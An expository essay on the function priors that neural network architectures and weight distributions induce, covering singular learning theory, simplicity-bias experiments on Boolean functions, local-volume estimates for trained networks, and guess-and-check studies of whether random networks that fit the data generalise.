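In a less well-known experiment in the same paper, Wilson and Izmailov drew random weights for a PreResNet-20 and measured how the correlation between its outputs for a CIFAR-10 photograph and a damaged copy fell as the damage increased. Here they did compare the network with other models, a linear model and a Gaussian kernel. They set the kernel's width so that its average correlation between different photographs matched the network's, at about 0.9. The network's correlations fell more slowly for all types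 of damage except snow, fog, and changes in brightness or saturation. So its prior is robust to many distortions that leave a photograph recognisable. Wilson and Izmailov also say that the model treats images of the same class as highly correlated, but this experiment doesn't test that, because it compares each photograph only with copies of itself.

### Attention before training

Attention layers have a different symmetry. If a transformer is given no information about token order, and every token can attend to every other, then rearranging the tokens rearranges the outputs in the same way, whatever the weights are.

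Transformers for images usually cut each picture into square patches and treat every patch as a token. Suppose the layer that takes the patches as input has independent Gaussian weights, and an independent random vector marks each position. By the argument about scrambled pixels, the prior then stays the same if we rearrange the pixels inside every patch in the same way, or rearrange the patches in the same way in every picture. The prior depends on which pixels share a patch but not on which patches are neighbours, so it assumes more about spatial layout than a fully connected network's prior and less than a convolutional network's.

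*Making Transformers Logical* (2026) likewise notes that the usual random weights produce unstructured attention patterns. Other researchers have proposed starting from weights that produce structured patterns, but the paper warns that training may not preserve them. A Bayesian prior with the same structure would behave differently because it affects the probability of every weight setting, not just the starting point.

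Language models are less symmetric, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token's vector is therefore never averaged with others, while later ones become more alike. In trained language models, many tokens direct much of their attention to the first one. Li and colleagues, who measured the token preferences of untrained GPT-2 models, traced this "attention sink" to the difference between the first token and later ones. They could also tell which random starting weights a model came from even after extensive training, so training does not erase every trace of the initial function.

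*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers prefer simple functions, and do so more strongly than LSTMs, an older type of sequence network. Much of this evidence concerns what transformers learn by gradient descent, so it is indirect evidence about their function prior. The prior can be studied theoretically because transformers also approach a Gaussian process as the number of attention heads (parallel attention computations in a layer) goes to infinity, as *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) explains. But the convolutional case shows that such a limit can lose an effect of connectivity that may matter in networks of realistic size.

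## How much of weight space each function occupies

A network's design determines which functions are typical under its prior. P(f) also varies between functions within a single network, often by many orders of magnitude, because far more weight settings compute some functions than others.

### Two crossing lines

The network f(x) = w₁w₂x from the first section computes a line with slope w₁w₂. The weight pairs that give a slope of 1 satisfy w₁w₂ = 1 and form a hyperbola in the (w₁, w₂) plane. The slope is 0 whenever either weight is zero, so the weight pairs that compute the zero function form the two coordinate axes.

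A random draw never lands exactly on any of these curves, so we have to allow each slope a small margin. With independent standard normal weights, the probabilities are:

| Margin | Slope within the margin of 0 | Slope within the margin of 1 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 22% | 2.7% | 8 |
| 0.001 | 0.51% | 0.027% | 19 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00095% | 0.000027% | 35 |

If the slope were a single standard normal weight, the ratio would be about 1.6 at every margin. When the slope is the product of two such weights, the ratio keeps growing as the margin shrinks, because the density of the slope is infinite at zero. If w₁ = t, the slope is within ε of zero whenever w₂ is within ε/|t| of zero. The band of suitable weights around each axis therefore gets wider towards the origin, and adding up its width gives a factor of ln(1/ε) that no other slope has.

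### Spare units

The same cross appears in a larger network whenever the network has more units than it needs to represent the function. An extra unit's incoming weights can take any values without affecting the function if its output weight is zero, and its output weight can take any value if its incoming weights are all zero.

A spare unit can also supply part of another unit's contribution to the function. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. If such a network has more units than a function needs, then outside some degenerate cases, every setting of the weights that produces the function comes from splitting a needed unit into several copies that respond to the same direction of the input, or from adding units that contribute nothing.

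A unit can be split in two by multiplying all its weights by √c for one copy and by √(1 − c) for the other. The copies contribute shares c and 1 − c of the original output, so the function stays the same. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so the Gaussian prior has equal density at every c between 0 and 1. Since every c fits the data equally well, the posterior keeps the prior's uncertainty about c even with infinitely many examples.

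A function that needs every unit has none of this freedom. So if "simple" means "computable with few units", each simple function should correspond to more weight settings. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) likewise attribute the bias towards simple functions to redundant parameters.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which quantifies this freedom. Classical statistics assumes that different parameters always give different models, as Daniel Murfet explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Models that violate this assumption, including neural networks, are called singular.

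Take a weight setting that computes the function of interest, and let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss per example is at most c higher. For small c, this volume shrinks roughly like

V(c) ∝ c^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If all N weights in a network matter, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √c, so λ = N/2. Redundant weights make λ smaller, so the volume shrinks more slowly as c decreases.

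With n training examples, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−n × loss). Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute very little, so the useful volume is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the region's contribution to the marginal likelihood is therefore approximately

n × (loss per example) + λ log n

The posterior favours regions where this sum is small. The penalty for a worse fit grows linearly with the number of examples, while the penalty for a large λ grows only logarithmically.

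In the two-weight network, λ is 1/2 for every slope, and the zero function has only the extra logarithm in its favour. The difference is much larger for a single linear unit with ten inputs,

f(x) = v(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)

Setting v to zero is enough to compute the zero function, so λ = 1/2. For any other function, all ten coefficients have to be right, so λ = 5. At c = 0.0001, c^λ is 0.01 for the zero function and 10⁻²⁰ for the others. Now suppose that the best nonzero function improves the loss by 0.01 per example. Its advantage in fit, 0.01n, exceeds its disadvantage, 4.5 log n, only after about 3,700 examples. (This ignores constants, which could change the number considerably.)

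Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on threshold units discussed in the first section, doubts that any of this explains generalisation. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse uses a polynomial with 15 weights as a counterexample. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. This model is also singular, but is still only a polynomial of degree four.

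The prior over functions also depends strongly on how the weights are arranged. In one polynomial model, the constant term is a single weight and the coefficient of x⁴ is the product of five weights. With standard normal weights, the coefficient of x⁴ lies within 0.1 of zero about 60% of the time, compared with 8% for the constant term, so the prior favours polynomials of low degree. Swapping the two arrangements would reverse this preference, even though both versions can represent exactly the same polynomials and have isotropic Gaussian priors over their weights.

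One commenter under the post argues that neural networks differ from this polynomial because simpler functions leave their weights more freedom to vary. A ReLU network with one input computes a series of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the kink between them disappears, and changing the weights can then move this hidden kink along the line without changing the function. Skalse agrees that this is probably true of neural networks, but points out that it depends on how networks use their weights and doesn't follow from the general theory.

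Skalse also criticises the theory for abstracting away from the weight prior and the map from weights to functions. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, objects that λ depends on this map. He also cites Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's excess generalisation error is about λ/n for large n.

Foré is right about the map, but Skalse's argument about the prior also largely holds. The learning coefficient λ is the same for any smooth prior that is positive near the best weights, and the prior's density there only adds a constant to the sum above. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and one with standard deviation 8 therefore give the same learning coefficients, although their function priors can be very different. The constant is negligible only when n is very large. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, notes that the standard theory assumes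 the size of the dataset goes to infinity, and derives a related bound on prediction error that also covers inputs unlike the training data.

### Volume depends on the measure

Before we can compare volumes in weight space, we have to decide how to measure them. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged but can turn a broad low-loss region into a narrow one. Ordinary volume can also be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found this with a set of handwritten digits in which several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without having an effect.

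A Bayesian avoids infinite volumes because the weight prior is a measure with a total of 1, so the probability P(f) of each function f is well defined. But a function's volume cannot justify the prior, because we need the prior to calculate the volume. Someone who says that good functions "fill most of weight space" has already chosen a Gaussian or similar prior.

A smaller ambiguity remains when we condition on an exact real-valued function, because the weights that compute it usually have total probability zero. Rügamer surrounds these weights with a tube of constant width and shrinks the width to zero. For the two crossing lines, the tube's probability stays spread along the lines. Conditioning instead on slopes within ε of zero gives a different answer, because that band is wider near the crossing point and nearly all of its probability concentrates there as ε shrinks. The problem does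 not arise for classifiers on a fixed set of inputs, because each labelling the network can produce normally occupies a region of weight space with positive probability.

### A bound from description length

Spare units suggest that simple functions should be probable. Algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of descriptions, offers a more general argument. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs f. The bound is

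P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f.

A comment under Skalse's post sketches why a bound of this kind should hold. If f has probability 1/1,024, an efficient code that gives shorter codewords to more probable functions can identify f with about 10 bits. Adding a description of the network and its prior turns those bits into a complete program for f. So K(f) is at most about −log₂ P(f) plus a constant, and rearranging gives the bound with a = 1. A function that takes 100 bits to describe therefore cannot have a probability much above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, unless the description of the network is long enough to contain most of the function's description.

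Guillermo Valle-Pérez and his colleagues applied the bound to neural networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The bound requires that the map from weights to functions be simple compared with the functions, and that many weight settings give the same function. Neural networks seem to meet both conditions.

However, the bound only limits how probable complex functions can be, so a simple function can still be rare or even impossible. AND and XOR have very short descriptions, but the threshold unit in the first section gives both probability zero. According to the same comment, ordinary polynomial fitting also satisfies the bound and can generalise very badly. On this view, a good architecture gives high probability to more of the useful simple functions than a bad one does.

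The prior of a very wide network may also be rather different from one that favors short programs. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* suggests that on Boolean inputs, a function under this prior is a weighted sum of XORs, and the prior variance of each weight depends on how many inputs its XOR involves. An XOR of twenty inputs has a very short program, but under such a prior it could be much less probable than an XOR of two. The author describes the calculation as loose, but it fits the earlier result that the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the input vectors and the angles between them.

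No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) for every f, so researchers write the function's outputs as a string of zeros and ones and use a Lempel-Ziv score, which is low for strings that repeat earlier pieces of themselves. This is a reasonable substitute, but it depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Swapping two input variables of a fully connected network with independent, identically distributed weights never changes the probability of a function, but it can change the score. Valle-Pérez and his colleagues found that probability also correlates with other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function. The rigorous version of the bound applies only to Kolmogorov complexity itself, and only when it is large.

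The argument also does not prove that any particular network is biased. If every function had the same probability, the bound would still hold.

### A network with a proven bias

Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that the bias exists for threshold units. They showed that every number of ones from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 is equally likely. The proof fixes the sizes of the n weights and varies only their signs. The 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely, and each produces a different number of ones. With two weights, the first larger in size, the patterns (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) give three, two, one and zero ones, respectively.

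Many more functions have a balanced mixture of zeros and ones, so each of them occupies a smaller share of weight space on average. With seven inputs, the constant-zero function occupies 1/128 of weight space, while the seven functions with exactly one 1 together occupy another 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. The functions with 64 ones also occupy 1/128 in total, but there are far more of them.

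This is a bias towards unbalanced outputs, which is only one kind of simplicity. A function that copies one of its inputs is very simple, although half its outputs are ones. Mingard and colleagues sampled random units and found a further bias towards regular strings among functions with the same number of ones, which was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones. They also proved that, in very wide networks, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards unbalanced outputs, which fits the drift of deep ReLU networks towards constant functions.

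### Counting functions of seven inputs

Real-valued functions are hard to count, so much of the evidence on P(f) comes from Boolean functions of seven variables. These variables have 128 possible combinations of values, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. Valle-Pérez and his colleagues sampled up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and counted how often each function appeared.

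The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. The most common function therefore appeared in about 1% of random networks. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Gaussian and uniform weight distributions with various variances gave almost the same relation between rank and probability.

If this pattern continues down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. But 10¹⁰ samples are too few to measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰, so most of that range is extrapolation. The same formula implies that the million most common functions account for only about 16% of the total probability. Most random networks compute functions too rare to measure individually, and a plot of the common functions omits them.

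### Changing the bias on purpose

In the most informative experiment, published in 2025, Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity to solve this problem. P(K) is the total probability of all functions with a Lempel-Ziv score of K. It depends on how probable each function is and how many there are, and that number roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

Their networks had seven Boolean inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. They drew 10⁸ sets of Gaussian weights at scales σ_w between 1 and 8. Large weights make tanh networks chaotic, which weakens the preference for simple functions.

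At σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat because each extra bit of complexity doubled the number of functions but roughly halved the probability of each. At σ_w = 8, random networks nearly always computed complex functions.

The prior at σ_w = 8 still strongly favoured each simple function over a typical complex one. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, which would give each a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, too small to measure directly with 10⁸ samples. But there are so many complex functions that even this preference was too weak to outweigh their number.

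An idealised calculation shows how sensitive the result is. Let complexity run from 0 to 128 bits, with 2^K functions at each level and P(f) proportional to 2^(−αK):

| α | Simplest function compared with the most complex | Random networks with a complexity of 64 bits or less | Complexity at which a target becomes too improbable to learn from 64 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 × 10³⁸ times as probable | about half | about 57 bits |
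| 0.65 | 10²⁵ times as probable | about 1 in 5.5 million | about 26 bits |
| 0 | equally probable | about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ | no target is probable enough |

The last column compares the target with unrelated functions, which fit 64 labels by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. If the prior gives the target a probability below this, functions that fit by chance will outweigh it in the posterior. The calculation ignores functions that are almost the same as the target, which help in practice. Reducing α from 1 to 0.65 leaves a very strong preference for simple functions but more than halves the complexity that the learner can handle.

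Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fit every label, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for targets of different complexity. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training labels did no better than chance on any target.

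With σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas with σ_w = 8, the functions were typically more complex.

### Why this is better evidence than a correlation

Earlier studies had shown that random networks prefer simple functions and that trained networks generalise well. Some other property of the networks could have explained the generalisation, and this was hard to rule out with ReLU networks because their bias towards simple functions hardly changes with the weight scale. With tanh networks, Mingard and colleagues could weaken this bias by changing the weight scale, while keeping the architecture, data and training method the same. Generalisation got worse where a weaker bias towards simplicity should hurt it.

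They also used the prior to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. For each level of complexity K, they multiplied its prior probability P(K) by the chance that functions at that level fit m training examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits them with probability about (1 − ε)^m, and they averaged this over the five functions with the smallest errors at each level. The predictions matched the main trends for both weight scales and several training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

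In another test, they discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity, the uniform learner's error grew steadily. The error of networks with σ_w = 1 hardly changed, so their ability to represent complex functions did little harm. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's distinction between support and inductive bias, because the limit changes the support but not the prior's ranking of the remaining functions.

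In this experiment, the weight scale determines both the prior and the starting point of gradient descent. Chaotic networks also have exploding gradients, so some of the extra errors at σ_w = 8 could come from training rather than the prior. The prediction from P(K) makes this less likely, because it involves no gradient descent. In a similar setup with squared error, exact Gaussian-process posteriors also closely matched the trained networks. Whether gradient descent follows P(f) more generally is a separate question.

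Mingard and colleagues could not calculate these predictions for images. They trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that larger weights and more layers led to worse generalisation. For MNIST, they also estimated complexity from how often small changes to an image cross a decision boundary, and random networks with larger weights were more complex by this measure. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the smaller weight scale shrank. These results agree with the Boolean ones, but they are closer to the correlations that the main experiment was meant to improve on.

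Mingard and colleagues describe the bias as an inbuilt Occam's razor. Sterkenburg replies in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that any predictor has some simplicity bias, and Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about priors. The experiment is still not trivial, because the Lempel-Ziv score does not depend on the network and P(K) did not have to be nearly flat, as the result at σ_w = 8 shows. Sterkenburg's point does apply to extending the result to real tasks, which requires real data to be simple in the same sense.

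A flat P(K) is also something a person could believe. It corresponds roughly to having no idea how complex the true function is.

### The probability of a trained network

Counting works only when random networks compute the same function more than once. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a related quantity, which they call local volume. They start from a trained network and consider the region of surrounding weight settings that behave almost identically, usually allowing an average KL divergence of up to 0.01 nats between the trained network's predictions and those of the other network. Local volume is the probability that a draw from the Gaussian used to initialise the network lands in this region.

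To estimate this volume, Scherlis and Belrose choose random directions from the anchor and measure how far they can move along each before the network's behaviour changes too much. With N weights and a flat measure, the volume is proportional to the average of the N-th power of this distance. (For a Gaussian, they add up the density along each direction instead.) In a network with 31 million weights, making the distance 1% longer multiplies its contribution by about 10^134,000. The average therefore depends almost entirely on a few exceptionally long directions, which random sampling is likely to miss. They improve the search by using information that the Adam training algorithm already stores to sample more often from directions to which the network seems less sensitive.

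They applied this method to Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated that the probability of randomly drawing a network within 0.01 nats of it is 1 in 10^360,000,000.

That is a factor of about 10¹² for each weight, as if every weight had to be correct to twelve digits. But people routinely run language models with weights rounded to about three digits. So either the estimate is much too low, or many of the trained weights lie far in the tails of the initial Gaussian, where the density is tiny. Scherlis and Belrose say that they do not know how close their estimate is to the true value. Their method is very unlikely to overestimate by much, so the estimate is best treated as a lower bound. It also covers only one region of weight space. Reordering the hidden units, for example, gives networks in other regions that compute the same function.

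Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. In both Pythia 31M and an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, the estimated volume fell during training, which makes sense if the networks were learning more complex functions. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" version of the image classifier, which fit its training data but was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Its estimated volume was larger than the normal version's for much of training, then fell below it at about the time the poisoned network began to overfit. By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller estimated volume and generalised worse.

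This fits the idea that badly generalising functions occupy less of weight space. But the poisoned network had to learn additional wrong answers, which may take up weights that an ordinary bad solution would leave free. So the result is little evidence about the bad solutions that a Bayesian posterior would normally contain.

The method may also miss the redundancy that singular learning theory describes. When Scherlis and Belrose changed the permitted difference in behaviour, the estimated volume scaled with an exponent of roughly N/2, where N is the number of weights, as though every weight mattered. They suggest this is because they measured behaviour instead of loss, or because a Gaussian limits how far the flat directions extend. Sampling random directions could also produce this scaling, since a random direction almost always changes some sensitive weights, even if the network has many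 redundant ones.

Comparing a good network with a bad one also ignores how many of each there are, as does Gelada and Buckman's comparison of two functions. Pakman and colleagues therefore define the volume hypothesis differently from Scherlis and Belrose. They take all the weight settings that fit the training data and ask how much of that volume generalises well. They point out that the answer depends on data outside the training set, so it cannot be a property of the network alone.

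## Do random networks that fit the data generalise?

The most direct test of an induced function prior is to draw random weights, keep only the networks that reproduce every training label, and measure how often these networks are right on new inputs. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) call this procedure guess and check in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. It involves no gradient descent, so if the remaining networks predict well, their accuracy must come from the architecture and the weight prior.

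### Exact samples from the posterior

When the labels contain no noise, conditioning on them only removes the weights that fail to fit, so guess and check draws exact, independent samples from the posterior, as in Neal's toy classifier. Its good results therefore can't come from a bad approximation of the posterior, which Gelada and Buckman suspected was the cause for Bayesian neural networks in general.

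The drawback is the number of draws, which averages 1/P(S) for each network that fits. If the prior made every labelling of m images from two classes equally likely, that would be 2^m draws, or 65,536 for 16 images and 4.3 billion for 32. A better prior needs fewer draws, but the number still tends to grow exponentially with the number of images. Most experiments with guess and check therefore use two classes and no more than about 32 training images.

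### What the success rate implies about the error

The share of random networks that fit the training data is an estimate of P(S), and it also limits how badly those networks can generalise. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez and his colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, one of a family of results about functions drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. Let ε be the average error rate of networks drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

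−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

For large m, the term ln(2m/δ) matters little, and the bound is roughly −ln(1 − ε) ≤ −ln P(S)/m. For 100 examples with two classes, it gives these limits on the error:

| P(S) | Rough bound | Full bound with δ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (uniform prior over labellings) | 0.50 | 0.54 |

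So a uniform prior guarantees nothing better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems require.

The rough bound is easier to interpret when rearranged as 1 − ε ≥ P(S)^(1/m). The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the training labels' probabilities, each conditional on the labels before it. When P(S) = 10⁻¹⁰ and m = 100, this mean is about 79%, so networks drawn from the posterior should be right at least about 79% of the time.

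This bound uses the total probability of all functions that fit the data, whereas the bound in the section on Gelada and Buckman used the probability of a single function, P(f). It therefore still works when the exact true function has negligible probability.

Valle-Pérez and his colleagues calculated the bound for 10,000 training images from each of three datasets, with the ten classes merged into two. They estimated P(S) from the Gaussian-process limit and compared the bound with the errors of trained networks.

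| Dataset | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are loose, and nearly useless for CIFAR-10, but they rank the datasets correctly. They also rise with the true error as more labels are corrupted.

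The bound of 13.4% implies that P(S) for MNIST was about 10⁻⁶²⁰. That is far larger than the 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ of a uniform prior, but guess and check would still need around 10⁶²⁰ draws to find one network that fits.

The approximation Valle-Pérez and his colleagues used for P(S) seems to overestimate probabilities, which would make the bounds too low. A bigger problem is that the bound applies to samples from the posterior, while the errors in the table come from networks trained with variants of gradient descent. To connect the two, they assumed that gradient descent samples close to uniformly from the weights that fit the data. They called this assumption informal, and most of the later work tests some version of it.

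### The volume hypothesis

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang and colleagues had already found that the choice of training method affects generalisation less than one might expect. They trained the same image classifier with eleven methods that use gradients and two that don't. All thirteen trained networks generalised far better than a linear model, so Huang and colleagues suggested that the shape of the loss function was the main cause.

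Chiang and colleagues went further with guess and check. Their volume hypothesis is that networks generalise because good solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data. (Scherlis and Belrose include a second claim in their version, that the training method is more likely to find solutions with larger volumes.)

Chiang and colleagues used a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, which they drew uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after seeing 2 to 32 examples. This network can fit the training images while misclassifying all the test images. Yet the random networks that fit the training images did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

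However, this result compares only networks with similar training loss. Multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a large number can make its loss on correctly classified images arbitrarily small, so Chiang and colleagues first rescaled every layer to a standard size. They then sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared random and trained networks within each bin. They acknowledge that without the bins, gradient descent would do much better than random sampling, because most random networks that fit the data have a relatively high loss.

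I think the comparison without bins is the right test of the prior. When the labels are free of noise, the posterior contains every network that classifies the training images correctly, however small its margin. Keeping only the low-loss networks samples from a different posterior, which also requires a comfortable margin.

Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets, searching for better weights without gradients, for instance by changing one weight at a time. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. But a step-by-step search doesn't sample weights in proportion to their volume, and Chiang and colleagues note that these experiments don't directly support the hypothesis.

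### A better starting point for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that gradient descent had been at a disadvantage because starting weights between −1 and 1 are too large for this network. They produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. Training then practically stops, with some images still very near the decision boundary.

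The usual starting weights are smaller in layers whose units have many inputs. This hardly affects guess and check, since changing the scale of a layer in a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications, but it makes a large difference to gradient descent. For LeNet with eight images each of the digits 0 and 7, the average test accuracies were:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
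| Gradient descent from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from the usual starting weights | 96.3% |
| Gradient descent from networks found by guess and check | 95% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where Peleg and Hein took 500 random networks that already fit all 16 images, with an average test accuracy of 82.5%, and trained them further with gradient descent. Nearly all of them improved. The weights that fit the data therefore include much better solutions, but these occupy only a small part of their volume.

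This is evidence against the volume hypothesis for small datasets, at least if "good" means as good as gradient descent. It doesn't show that the prior is uninformative, because random networks that fit only 16 images reach 82.8% accuracy, while a uniform prior over labellings would give 50%. Peleg and Hein also ran guess and check with 128 images of 0s and 7s. Labelling those images by coin toss would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, on average, to get them all right. If each network that fit took ten billion draws to find, the PAC-Bayes bound would limit the average error of such networks to 22%.

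### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the width of LeNet for MNIST, which took it from 269 weights to 43,746, and ran similar tests with a fully connected network and a small residual network. Wider networks generalised better after gradient descent. With guess and check, neither the accuracy nor P(S) changed much, apart from a small improvement for the narrowest versions of LeNet on CIFAR-10.

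This is expected from the Gaussian-process limit. Once a network is wide enough, making it wider barely changes its function prior, so its posterior barely changes either. The further improvement from gradient descent must therefore come from how training uses the extra units. Peleg and Hein found that wider trained networks had decision boundaries farther from the training images.

Chiang and colleagues reported that width helps guess and check, but that result depends on how one measures the loss. They divided each network's outputs by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, which Peleg and Hein consider misleading for comparing different widths. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by how steeply the output can change with the input, accuracy within a loss bin fell as width increased. The average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data does not depend on the choice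 of divisor.

Extra layers made guess and check worse in every architecture. They also made gradient descent worse or left it about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. P(S) also fell with depth, which they take as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions.

Another explanation seems at least as likely to me. A deep ReLU network with random weights tends to put almost all inputs in one class. Such functions are too simple to fit a training set with equal numbers of 0s and 7s, so P(S) would fall for the opposite reason. Peleg and Hein mention this preference for constant predictions when discussing why random networks can fit small training sets less often than coin tosses would, but they don't apply it to depth.

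### A case with a proof

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorisation, in which the learner has partial information about a table of numbers and represents the table as a product of matrices. This amounts to a simple neural network, which they study with and without nonlinear activations. They prove that guess and check generalises worse as the width increases, and that it does worse than gradient descent. They also prove that it generalises better as the depth increases.

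A table with two rows and two columns shows why this could happen. Suppose we know three entries:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? |

If the network has a single hidden unit, each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. The second row must then be three times the first, so the missing entry is 6. With many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many such products. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the four entries become independent normal variables as the width grows, which is the useless white-noise prior that Wilson warned about. The three known entries then give no information about the fourth, so its prediction stays at the prior mean of 0.

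Depth has the opposite effect. When we multiply many random matrices of a fixed size, the rows of the product become nearly proportional to one another. A deep network's prior therefore favours tables with nearly proportional rows, and the true table in this kind of problem usually comes close to this.

So depth helps guess and check in this problem but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's. In both, depth makes a particular kind of function more probable, and whether this helps depends on the target.

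### Sampling when guessing is impossible

Two studies that measured volume without guessing reached more favourable conclusions than Peleg and Hein did. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) found that most of the weight space that fits a simple spiral-shaped dataset generalises very well, and more so in deeper networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2026) then used methods from molecular dynamics on larger training sets. In many of their models, typical weights with a low training loss generalised at least as well as weights found by carefully tuned gradient descent.

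Pakman and colleagues suspected that the conclusions differed because of the amount of data, so they studied ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Because guessing the labels of 600 such images correctly would take 10⁶⁰⁰ draws, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, on networks whose weights are all −1 or 1.

Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The estimate of g starts out equal for all combinations of A and Q, and a random walk through the weight settings repeats three steps:

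1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually three to nine, and calculate the new A and Q.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current A and Q by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.

The third step makes the walk less likely to return to combinations it has visited often. When it has visited all of them about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and resets the counts, so later corrections are smaller. If one combination contains a thousand times as many weight settings as another, the walk visits both equally often only once their estimates of g also differ by a factor of about a thousand. The final estimates therefore give the relative volumes.

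Pakman and colleagues let the walk pass through networks that misclassified up to five training images, so it could move between different regions of networks that fit the data perfectly. They also restricted it to networks with test accuracies in a range around the most common one. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

They compared three convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights. For the basic network, the table shows the test accuracy at which the volume of perfect fits peaks, next to the accuracy of gradient descent. I added the ratio of the two error rates.

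| Dataset | Training images | Random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

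Chance accuracy is 10%, so typical random networks that fit the data again generalise, though less well than trained ones. The gap shrinks as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's own bias matters most when data are scarce.

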